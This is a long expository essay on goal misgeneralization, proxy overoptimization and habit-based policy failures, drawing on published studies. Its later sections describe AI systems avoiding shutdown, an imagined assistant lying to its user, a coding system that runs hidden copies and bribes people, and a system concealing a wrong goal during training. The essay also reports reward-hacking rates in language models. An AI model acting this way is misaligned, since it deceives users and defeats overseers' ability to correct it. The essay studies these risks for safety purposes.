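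Random error in the proxy would not by itself produce this curve. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for high noise, so the true value rises less than the proxy does. But Gao and colleagues showed that it still rises steadily if the true value and the noise are both normally distributed. A fall in true value means that the error is of another kind, such as one that grows in unusual answers.

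Later studies have extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the data behind the proxy. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

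√min(ln M, K).

Raising K much beyond ln M therefore brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. In their experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely, although a curve using ln M instead of its square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Ignoring constants, this 500-fold increase in comparisons roughly doubles the safe K and raises the achievable gain by about 40%, so more feedback makes a proxy safer to optimize, but very slowly.

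The same rise and fall appears when the reward is based on a written checklist. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions. A weaker AI judge marked its answers against the checklist, and a stronger judge checked its progress on a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

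A more accurate judge doesn't help with anything the checklist omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a strong judge. AI judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, but judges working without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less correct, concise and relevant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this pattern if completeness competes with the other qualities, as it may well do when longer answers make more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues consider their evidence for that explanation correlational.

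In these experiments, more optimization of the proxy increased the harm from its error, but using a larger model made surprisingly little difference. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between the proxy and gold scores. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with a weak judge, and undeserved credit grew by about the same amount in each. In the experiments by Yang, Guo and colleagues, models of three sizes all declined after their peaks, but the largest still finished with the best true score.

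### Whether more capable systems do worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported a more worrying result with agents trained from scratch. They wrote nine wrong rewards for the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control, then trained networks of very different sizes on each. With five of the nine, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

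One of the sudden drops came in a simulation of cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted to keep commutes short, and they used the average speed of all the cars as the proxy. Smaller networks merged their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those trying to join, so stopping the car raised the average speed. But the people in the stopped car never got to work, and the average commute became longer. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this.

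The kind of error mattered here too. Four of the nine rewards included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these did more harm as networks grew. The other five replaced a consideration with a different measure, ignored one, or monitored only part of the road, and four of these did more harm as networks grew. Nine cases chosen by the researchers are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the arithmetic of the two-way split. Network size is also only one kind of capability. In Riverraid, a reward with the wrong weights was harmless as networks grew, but training an agent on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

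Later research on language models has had mixed results. In the environment from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model exploited a flawed reward at a rate of 8%, an 8-billion-parameter model did so at 48%, and other models of about that size had higher rates. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on hidden tests of the same program. Even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

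This may be partly because stronger models exploit flaws only when honest solutions get difficult. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, most of which cheated more as tasks became harder. *EvilGenie* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of programming problems, found that cheating became rarer in successive Anthropic reasoning models but could not rule out that it was moving to harder tasks.

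Training also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model that had more reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The survey also warns against inferring a general effect of model size from comparisons between different models.

These results suggest that competence can also shrink an error in the goal, if the system uses it to infer what was intended. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from software, and a stronger model is better at working out what a test was meant to check. The agents that Pan and colleagues trained knew nothing about traffic except what the simulation and the wrong reward taught them, so all their capability went into pursuing that reward. But having the information is not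 enough. The agent that visited coloured spheres could observe its penalties and still followed the wrong partner.

### The cost of reaching the wrong targets

Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing or moving at random in that agent's world usually earns a reward of 0 or 1, since an aimless agent visits few spheres in any order. The agent therefore lost fairly little when its view was flipped and it got stuck, but its reward fell well below zero when it followed the wrong partner. Scoring that low took skill, because the agent had to reach one wrong sphere after another. Nobody had designed it to fail like this, and its training never rewarded following as such.

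Maximizing can also turn a misunderstanding into the worst available choice. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from two of its user's past choices. Both times she took a non-stop night flight, though one alternative was cheaper and another flew by day. The assistant correctly infers that she dislikes stops, but it also infers that she likes high prices and night flights, which is also consistent with both choices. Offered a new list, it books the flight she would like least, when picking at random would usually have served her better.

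Skill can also create the unfamiliar situation in which the goal goes wrong. In Tree Gridworld, another environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops and keeps learning while it runs. The grid holds up to 10 trees. With n trees standing, the chance of a new one appearing at each step is 0.3 × ln(1 + n)/ln 11, with a minimum of one in a million. That chance is about 29% with nine trees left and 9% with one. A new tree therefore takes about 11 steps on average to appear when one is left, and a million steps when none are.

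At first the agent moved at random and seldom chopped anything. While it was clumsy, getting better at chopping always brought more reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop trees as fast as possible" and "chop trees sustainably". Then it became good enough to fell every tree in most copies of its world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when few were standing, and both the forest and the reward recovered. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the agent still felled every tree, and the forest never grew back.

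Shah and colleagues classify the deforestation as goal misgeneralization. One could equally call it a gap in knowledge, since the agent had never experienced a shortage of trees and could not have learned how slowly they would grow back. Either way, a less skilful agent would have left some trees standing.

The Monster Gridworld experiment shows the same process with a smaller loss. Agents collect apples and pick up shields, which destroy the monsters chasing them. One agent trained only in short games, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. The wrong goal wasted some of the agent's effort, and the only loss was the apples it missed.

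### When a small error stays small

The loss stays limited if pursuing the proxy doesn't use up what the proxy omits. Pan and colleagues wrote one reward for Riverraid that encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true measure was the game score. Larger networks flew better and shot less, but their scores rose because they passed more checkpoints, which also earn points. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane motionless and earned a high proxy reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a system leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, a suitable proxy increases only when the true value does. But designers would then have to protect attributes they may not have thought of.

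A goal that the system can finish also limits the damage. If the proxy in the two-way split were "give x at least 60 units", even a perfect planner could stop at 60/40 and lose only 0.04. This works only if the planner treats the goal as finished once it reaches 60. If it is unsure how much it has delivered and maximizes the probability of having reached 60, it will keep moving units from y to x, because each one slightly raises that probability. Reserving 20 units for y is more dependable, because the loss then can't exceed 0.45, whatever the planner does.

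The distribution of the proxy's errors also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied optimization with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If very large errors are extremely rare (a light-tailed distribution), relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. If they are less rare (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies achieve an enormous proxy reward by exploiting the errors, with no more true value than the original model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warned that future rewards might not be, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

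A proxy can be useful if the system optimizes it only weakly. In the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, more optimization improves the true score up to a peak. Marklund and colleagues proved that an agent optimizing a proxy with very little information about people's preferences can still do better than an uninformed policy, if its optimization is limited enough. But stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward in the experiments of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It also requires some independent evidence of where the peak is, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true score starts to fall.

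## How habit-based policies fail in new situations

A planner with a slightly wrong goal does more damage as it gets better at predicting what its actions will lead to. A habit-based policy instead recognises a situation by certain cues, which trigger a response learned from the results of earlier actions, without predicting what that response will lead to. Drummond and Niv (2024) give the example of someone who takes a wrong turn towards their old address. Habits can depend closely on local cues, so a person walking home out of habit still turns left at the correct corner. Habits form because the responses used to work.

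A habit-based policy can fail in a new situation because no stored response matches it, because the matching response produces something nobody wants any more, or because a familiar cue means something else there.

### Small slips that lead somewhere unfamiliar

The tic-tac-toe table lacked entries because somebody enlarged the board, but a habit-based policy can also get into unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. *Imitation learning* trains a system to copy an expert. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, the system learns from recordings of what the expert did in each state. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to get back from the verge. If the copy drifts towards the verge, it is more likely to steer badly, which takes it further from anything in the recordings. Unlike a table with missing entries, a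 neural network always outputs some action, even in states where nothing in its training made that action sensible.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy's action differs from the expert's with an average probability of ε in the states that the expert visits. The bound then takes three steps to derive:

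1. Until its first slip, the copy visits the same states as the expert and pays the same costs.
2. The chance of at least one slip during the task is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε.
3. After a slip, the copy might do as badly as possible at every remaining step, which costs at most T.

Multiplying the chance of a slip by its greatest possible cost gives

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

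where J is the expected total cost. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the extra cost.

Some tasks do behave almost this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an exact formula for a system that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training the system always sees the correct previous item, but afterwards it has to use its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

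T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/4ε + 1/2.

This follows if a slip leaves the system wrong until another slip happens to correct it. The figures below use an error rate of one in a thousand (ε = 0.001).

| Steps | Mistakes if a slip affects only its own step | Mistakes in the sequence example | Upper bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

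A system that is right 99.9% of the time under training conditions gets more than a quarter of the longest sequence wrong.

The growth is slower if the system learns how to recover. In DAgger, a method proposed by Ross and colleagues, the copy acts, the expert says what it would have done in each state the copy reached, and the copy is retrained on the enlarged set of examples. Suppose a wrong action adds at most u more to the total penalty than the right one when the expert takes over afterwards, and the copy has an error rate of ε in the states it reaches by itself. Its extra penalty over T steps is then at most uTε. If u is 5, the bound over 1,000 steps at the same error rate is 5, compared with 1,000 previously. DAgger beat earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert to answer questions throughout training.

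For more than a decade, researchers commonly took quadratic growth to be a basic weakness of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often isn't. They looked at the chance ρ that the copy slips anywhere in a whole run, and bounded it directly instead of adding up the chances for each step. The extra cost is at most ρ times the largest possible cost of a run. Suppose the system trains on n recorded runs with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Then ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n and need not grow with the length of the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is no more than

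8T ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the system could have learned. A task that is ten times as long now costs ten times as much, rather than a hundred times. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's loss as a share of the maximum did not grow with the length of the run.

This result applies only when the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the system uses the same parameters at every step, and the system can represent the expert's policy. If the expert's choices vary at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length. Language models use the logarithmic loss and share parameters across steps, but the people whose writing they imitate would not always continue a sentence the same way. In simplified text-generation experiments by Foster and colleagues, length made little difference, though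 the results were less clear-cut than in the games.

The last condition is the hardest to meet for a system that learns habits from a planner, because fixed responses may be unable to reproduce everything the planner would do. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), which studies such cases, still describes learning from recordings as prone to compounding errors. Foster and colleagues also expect instability in practice, and consider existing theory too coarse to explain it. Their guarantee applies only while the world works as it did in the recordings, so it doesn't cover a system that learned by copying a driver and then meets a new kind of road.

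### Responses that outlive their use

A habit can also fail in familiar surroundings. Psychologists study this by changing the value of a reward after an animal has learned to earn it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less than the others. The lever produced no food during this test, so the rats could not have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have connected the lever with a particular food and taken its new value into account.

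These rats were therefore acting on a goal. In related experiments, Dickinson and other colleagues found that the habit appears after much longer training. The over-trained rat keeps pressing after the devaluation, even though it would reject the pellet if offered it. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review by Bouton (2021), reports that about 360 pairings of a press with a pellet can be enough to produce the habit.

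*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained the difference with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to, such as that pressing the lever delivers food and going to the food tray then obtains it. It works out the value of pressing by following this chain to the end, so if the food's value drops from 1 to 0, the value of pressing drops to 0 the next time it does this. A *model-free* learner stores only a number for each action, which summarises how much reward has followed it. The number for pressing is still 1 after the devaluation, because it contains no record of which food the reward was. It will fall only after the rat has pressed the lever again and experienced the result.

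Looking up a stored value takes almost no effort, whereas following a long chain of consequences is slow and may introduce an error at every link. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain about the action in question. In their simulations, long practice at a simple task favours the stored values. When there are two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience has to cover more possibilities, so the model-based system keeps control. Real rats likewise remain sensitive to devaluation, even after extensive training, when they have two actions and two rewards to choose from.

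A rat that gets the unpleasant food can revise the value it has stored, but a network whose training has finished will keep making an obsolete response indefinitely unless it has learned to adapt as it goes along. The CoinRun agent, which generally ignored the coin once the researchers had moved it, might have been repeating such a response, since running right had always led to reward during training.

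However, habits carry over to new situations less than a wrong goal does. Bouton reports that they weaken when the rat moves to a different box, and that they depend on context more than goal-directed actions do. A change of context or an unexpected reward can even make an old habit goal-directed again. Repetition alone doesn't always create a habit. In one series of experiments, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once they had an aversion to the food. Only about half of the tones had brought a reward. When every tone brought one, rats with similar training formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable. If so, habits take over in the most predictable surroundings, where checking the outcome seems least necessary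 and a later change is most likely to go unnoticed.

The over-training effect has been hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that all failed to produce it. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal than those who had practised twice.

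Other researchers argued that some people form habits so quickly that extra training adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected the simpler explanation that some participants still wanted the reward. Earlier studies had devalued a snack by letting people eat their fill of it, but anyone who was still a little hungry, or who wanted to save the snack for later, had a good reason to keep earning it. The researchers used money instead and turned one of the two outcomes into a loss. Among 107 students, one day of training had the same effect as three, and most students stopped responding for the outcome that now cost them money. Those who kept responding were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies and found that people looked more habitual when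 the devaluation had worked less well on them.

Some apparent habits were therefore goals that the experimenters had failed to remove. Testing an AI agent by making a reward worthless creates the same ambiguity. If the agent keeps behaving the same way, it may be acting out of habit, it may not have detected the change, or it may have been pursuing a different goal all along.

### Competent responses to the wrong cue

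A policy can also respond skilfully to a cue that no longer means what it meant in training. In a thought experiment from 2020, a lunar lander learns to land in a simulator. A landing pad is a patch of ground with a flag on either side, but in training every pad is also painted red. The lander learns to run its left thruster at 45% of full power and its right thruster at 50% when there is red ground to its left. It swaps the two settings when the red ground is to its right, and runs both thrusters at 35% when the red ground is directly below. On a real mission with a blue pad and a red crater, these rules steer the lander smoothly into the crater.

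The lander never compares possible actions or predicts where they will take it. Its failure still counts as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the lander flies capably to the wrong place. Better information about the moon wouldn't correct the mistake, because the lander already locates the red ground accurately.

Researchers who discussed the example disagreed about whether such an agent has a goal. One thought that it does, and that the rules only determine which objective applies in which situation. This researcher argued that an objective made of several pieces can still be simple, so people who examined the network should be able to find it. The example's author replied that one can make up an objective for anything, and that a calculator could be said to maximise the probability of displaying whatever it displays. A person who is told to become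 a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails is following an instruction with two branches, and it would be odd to describe this as maximising some combined quantity. The disagreement matters in practice because a method for inspecting networks that looks for an objective and a search procedure would find neither in the lander.

For an agent this simple, an obstacle would show whether it is planning or following habits. If there is a ridge between the lander and the red ground, the lander will fly into it because it has no rule for ridges. A planner trying to reach red ground would go over or around the ridge. So "It wants to reach red ground" predicts the lander's behavior well only when the way is clear.

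Several people doubted that rules like these could ever make an agent capable enough to be dangerous. The author replied by describing a larger agent whose outer layer only recognises situations and calls subroutines to handle them. The subroutines might prove a theorem or find the fastest route to Paris, and some could be very good at search. One critic had objected that humans evolved to search over possible actions, which suggests that bundles of rules don't work as well. The critic withdrew the objection after realising that the example allowed for search inside the subroutines.

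This larger agent would be harder to stop than the lander. If a misleading cue set its route-finder going towards the wrong city, closing a road would only make it look for another. A habit would have caused the mistake, but the agent would keep planning around obstacles until its outer layer recognised a different situation. So a system can be harmful even if it has no single overall goal.

### Whether language models plan or recombine

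Language models first learn by imitating human writing, which raises the question of how much they plan and how much they reuse what they have learned. *Context-dependent consequentialism* is an unfinished dialogue about this question. Consequentialism here means choosing actions for their results. The participants ask whether an AI that can complete a six-month machine learning research project would pursue its aims by every means available. One of them, Matt, distinguishes a system that pursues the same goal in all contexts from one that can pursue goals capably but whose goals depend on the context. He thinks great ability requires only the second.

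Suppose the project runs short of computing power, and the AI could get more by breaking into a server. A planner that searched through everything it knew would at least consider the break-in. Matt finds it plausible that a model trained on human data "just learns to combine humanlike tactics in new ways". Such a model might know exactly how to break into the server, and have no rule against it, but never think of doing so because it hadn't learned to use that tactic in research.

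On this view, how much a system knows doesn't determine how widely it plans. The same model might choose chess moves by looking ahead and tell jokes by repeating ones it has read. What a model can recall may also depend on the cue. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name.

The other participant describes systems ranging from those that repeat memorised sequences of actions to those that plan every action from the desired result, and argues that research requires something close to the second kind. Researchers constantly discover that they lack some knowledge or resource, look for a way to get it, and try another if the first fails. A model that had learned to do this in thousands of different contexts would presumably also do it when it ran short of computing power. Any really original project would contain at least ten steps further from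 the training data than the break-in. Matt has no refutation, but thinks an intuitive sense of "further" might be a poor guide to how a network generalises.

They also disagreed about whether habits would last. Matt imagined training a model to favour one scientist's style of research, so that it overlooked some effective strategies. The other participant expected a capable agent to notice, after months without progress, that it never had certain kinds of idea, and to look for them. In that case, habits that hinder an agent's goal would tend to wear off, but a wrong goal would not, because the agent would have no reason to see it as an obstacle.

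The dialogue contains arguments but no measurements, and an AI that does original research was more hypothetical when the dialogue was written than it is now. It does suggest a demanding test of whether a system plans. Observers must see the system overcome many different obstacles that are new to it, and must know enough about its training to rule out that it is repeating something it has learned.

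A copied driver that has left the road behaves erratically, but the over-trained rat and the lander do not. They keep making the same mistakes as skillfully as ever, and anyone who knew the cues could predict those mistakes. A rat that presses the lever out of habit may look identical to one that still wants the food until someone takes the lever away. The rat that wants the food can then search for another way to get it, while the habitual rat may have a response to whatever it comes across next but will not work out a new way to get the food.

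## Which failure does more harm

Researchers who distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure have usually considered goal misgeneralization more dangerous. A capable AI system with a wrong goal might find a way around people's attempts to correct it. Langosco and colleagues argued that such an agent can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas capability failures risk only accidents from incompetence. Mikulik made a similar judgement in *2-D Robustness* and compared the two failures to what AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called malign and benign ones. A commenter on the post thought that capability failures might go away as systems get larger, while alignment failures would get worse.

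Shah and colleagues reproduce the answers that two of OpenAI's language models gave when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, replied with more questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice. Only InstructGPT's answer would have been useful to a thief. Shah and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT had learned from innocuous questions to be informative whatever the question. They add that the people who rated its answers may have preferred the harmful ones, in which case the feedback was wrong.

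### How errors add up

Two hypothetical systems each decide how much of a budget to spend each day. The first has a slightly wrong goal and overspends by 0.1 units every day. The second has the right goal but spends erratically, with independent daily errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. On any one day, the second system's error is typically ten times as large. Over n days, however, the first system's errors add up to 0.1n, while the second system's errors partly cancel and typically add up to √n.

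| Decisions | Total from a bias of 0.1 | Typical total from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

If each decision has a bias of b and an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the accumulated bias equals the typical accumulated random error after (σ/b)² decisions. When σ is ten times b, this happens after 100 decisions. Halving the bias delays it to 400 decisions but doesn't prevent it.

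Planning widens the difference between the two failures, because a planner corrects mistakes in how it pursues a goal but not a mistake in the goal itself. A driver with the wrong address who misses a turn will find another route and still arrive at the wrong house. The driver notices the missed turn because it leads away from the address, but nothing along the way shows that the address is wrong.

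This arithmetic assumes that every decision adds a new loss, which isn't always true. A thermostat set 0.1 degrees too high keeps the room 0.1 degrees too warm, however many times it switches the heating on. The damage from a wrong goal grows when each decision uses up something that doesn't come back, like the money in the budget.

It also assumes that the erratic errors are independent. A copied driver that has drifted towards the verge is more likely to steer badly again, so its errors can compound instead of cancelling. Even a weak connection matters in the long run. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical total is

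σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of just 0.01, this comes to about 1,005 after 10,000 decisions, which is slightly more than the total from the bias.

The arithmetic shows that consistent errors eventually outgrow inconsistent ones, but a wrong goal is only one source of consistent errors. Habits can cause them too, as with the over-trained rat that kept pressing the lever for food it no longer wanted.

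### When people try to stop it

People wouldn't normally let a system overspend for 10,000 days, so the loss also depends on what happens when they step in. A habit-based policy doesn't predict the consequences of its responses, so it has no reason to treat an engineer who is about to switch it off as an obstacle. A goal-directed policy may have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue its goal afterwards.

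*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) works out when a trained agent would have such a reason. It starts from the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. Reward functions in the set can assign any values to states that never came up in training, so rearranging those values turns one goal in the set into another.

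The agent then meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or do something else. If it shuts down, it enters a final state and collects that state's reward once. Some of the other states within reach are repeatable, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them and collect their rewards again and again. The proof compares the goals that favour each choice:

1. Suppose that a goal in the set makes shutting down the best choice. A repeatable state pays out many times, so the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of them.
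2. Swap the shutdown state's reward with that of one repeatable state. The result is still in the set, because the swap affects nothing that happened in training, but now the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.
3. If there are n repeatable states, there are n possible swaps, and no two swaps ever produce the same goal. For every goal that favours shutdown, at least n others favour avoiding it.

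At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is half of them if there is one repeatable state and 90% if there are nine.

A repeatable state counts only if the agent gives future rewards enough weight. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, and the agent needs ten steps to reach a state where it can stay and collect a reward at every step. Staying there is worth γ⁹/(1 − γ) times as much as a single reward of the same size on the next step. This ratio is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9, so the state counts, but only about 0.004 when γ is 0.5, so it doesn't.

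Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions the result depends on. The agent must have learned a goal. Rewards can't be negative, since an agent that found every other state unpleasant would have a reason to shut down early. The agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The strongest assumption is that training picks a goal from the set at random, with every goal equally likely. Real training has inductive biases, which might favour the intended goal or one of the few goals under which the agent would accept shutdown.

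The theorem also describes an agent that declines to shut itself down, not one that resists someone else's attempt to shut it down. It does not require the goal to be wrong. An agent with exactly the intended goal could have the same reason to keep running, but its persistence would do less harm. If the goal is wrong, avoiding shutdown keeps people from correcting it.

Several later papers warn against reading too much into such results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this one is analytic rather than experimental, and considers it an open question whether the most advanced AI systems represent shutdown as a cost. A broader argument holds that AI systems will resist shutdown because self-preservation helps with so many goals. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), that argument needs substantial further assumptions to show that shutting them down will be catastrophically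 difficult. Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of disempowering humanity, though *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that it would lead to that if agents saw disempowering everyone as necessary to avoid being shut down. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the broader argument, but expects it to predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

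Resistance can also be milder than avoiding shutdown. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends at restaurants, so it learned to schedule her meetings in restaurants rather than wherever she preferred. During the pandemic, she asks it to set up a meeting with Bob, and it offers to book a table at a Thai restaurant. When she asks for a video call instead, it reminds her how much she has missed the curry there. She says she would rather not get sick, and it tells her that vaccinated people can't get COVID. Alice believes this and agrees to go, although the assistant knows she prefers video calls.

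A scheduler that only had a habit of suggesting restaurants would have made the same first offer. Alice might have had to repeat her request, but the scheduler wouldn't have tried to change her mind. The goal-directed assistant misleads her because her objection would keep it from booking a restaurant.

The story is hypothetical, and it requires more than a wrong goal. If Alice never refused a restaurant during training, the assistant had no practice in persuading her, so it would have to work out that a false statement would help. The story also requires that nothing else the assistant had learned, such as a tendency to be honest, was strong enough to stop it. A language model might well be able to mislead people but never consider doing so to book a table, just as Matt's research AI never considered breaking into a server.

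### When one mistake is enough

Correction is no help after an irreversible mistake. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster at each step. The chance that it gets through 1,000 steps safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of a disaster is about 63%. Over 10,000 steps, a disaster is almost certain. Later successes can't make up for a disaster in the way that underspending a budget on one day can make up for overspending on another.

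A system that reliably pursues a slightly wrong goal may do less harm than an erratic one. If it loses 0.1 units per step, it loses 100 units over 1,000 steps. If the erratic system has about a 63% chance over the same run of a disaster that ends the run and causes a loss of L units, its expected loss is 0.63L. The erratic system is therefore worse on average if L is more than about 158.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In its example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. This AI would not resist engineers who stepped in, but they might arrive too late. Combining several attempts makes a system less erratic, though this may be impractical when its actions can't be undone.

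An AI system that competently pursues a wrong goal can even prevent some accidents. Most goals that a power plant's controller might have would require the plant to stay intact, so a good planner would avoid a meltdown whether or not its goal was the intended one. But competence prevents only the disasters that would interfere with the goal. The coding agent that maintained an electricity grid had a reason to prevent frequent small outages, but a catastrophic blackout might count toward its goal as just one more outage.

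Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, so on average one fails per day. If they fail independently, people or other copies can usually cover for any that fail. If they all respond badly to the same rare cue, nothing goes wrong for almost three years on average, and then all 1,000 fail at once. The average number of failures is the same, but a road network that can handle one malfunctioning car a day may not be able to handle 1,000 on the same morning.

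Such a cue could be something that had never changed before. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a major world war. If one of these changed in a world with many powerful AI systems, a few might fail. Their failures would make conditions even less familiar to the others, which could cause a cascade of failures. Shah and colleagues were writing about wrong goals, but habits that depend on the same fixed features could fail in the same way.

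Capability failures risk only accidents, but accidents can be very large. Evidence is mixed on whether these failures will go away as systems get larger. Hägele and colleagues found, in models from mid-2025, that larger models made fewer errors overall, but on hard tasks the remaining errors were no less erratic, and sometimes more so. Hägele and colleagues also expect people to give more powerful models longer and more complex tasks. If developers halve the chance of disaster per step from 0.1% to 0.05%, but users respond by setting tasks of 3,000 steps instead of 1,000, the chance of a disaster during a task rises from 63% to 78%.

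### Who notices

How long a recoverable failure lasts depends on who is in a position to see it.

| Who is watching | When the system flails | When it competently pursues a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A user | The system stops, repeats itself or produces something useless. | The work looks finished, and the user may be pleased with it. |
| A developer who tracks a proxy score | The score usually drops. | The score holds steady or rises. |
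| A tester who measures the intended outcome | The system fails the test. | The system fails only if the test includes a situation where the two goals differ. |
| Someone who bears the cost | The breakdown is obvious. | The loss may be hard to trace to the system. |

In the traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues used, a developer watching the average speed would have seen an improvement. A driver stuck on the ramp would have known that something was wrong, but not that the system was holding the car there so that other cars could go faster.

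A system's pursuit of a proxy goal can go unnoticed as long as doing good work is the best way to achieve it. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system whose goal is to get people to click "merge", the button that accepts its changes to a program. At first it gets the most clicks by writing useful code, so it looks like a productive programmer. Later, once it has learned enough about the world, it runs hidden copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, though they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. The early part of the story, in which the system writes useful code to get clicks, requires no superhuman ability.

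A system could also hide a wrong goal deliberately. If it knows that people will shut it down for acting badly, it can behave throughout training exactly as a system with the intended goal would. To do this, it must understand its own situation as well as have a wrong goal. A habit-based policy would have no reason to do it.

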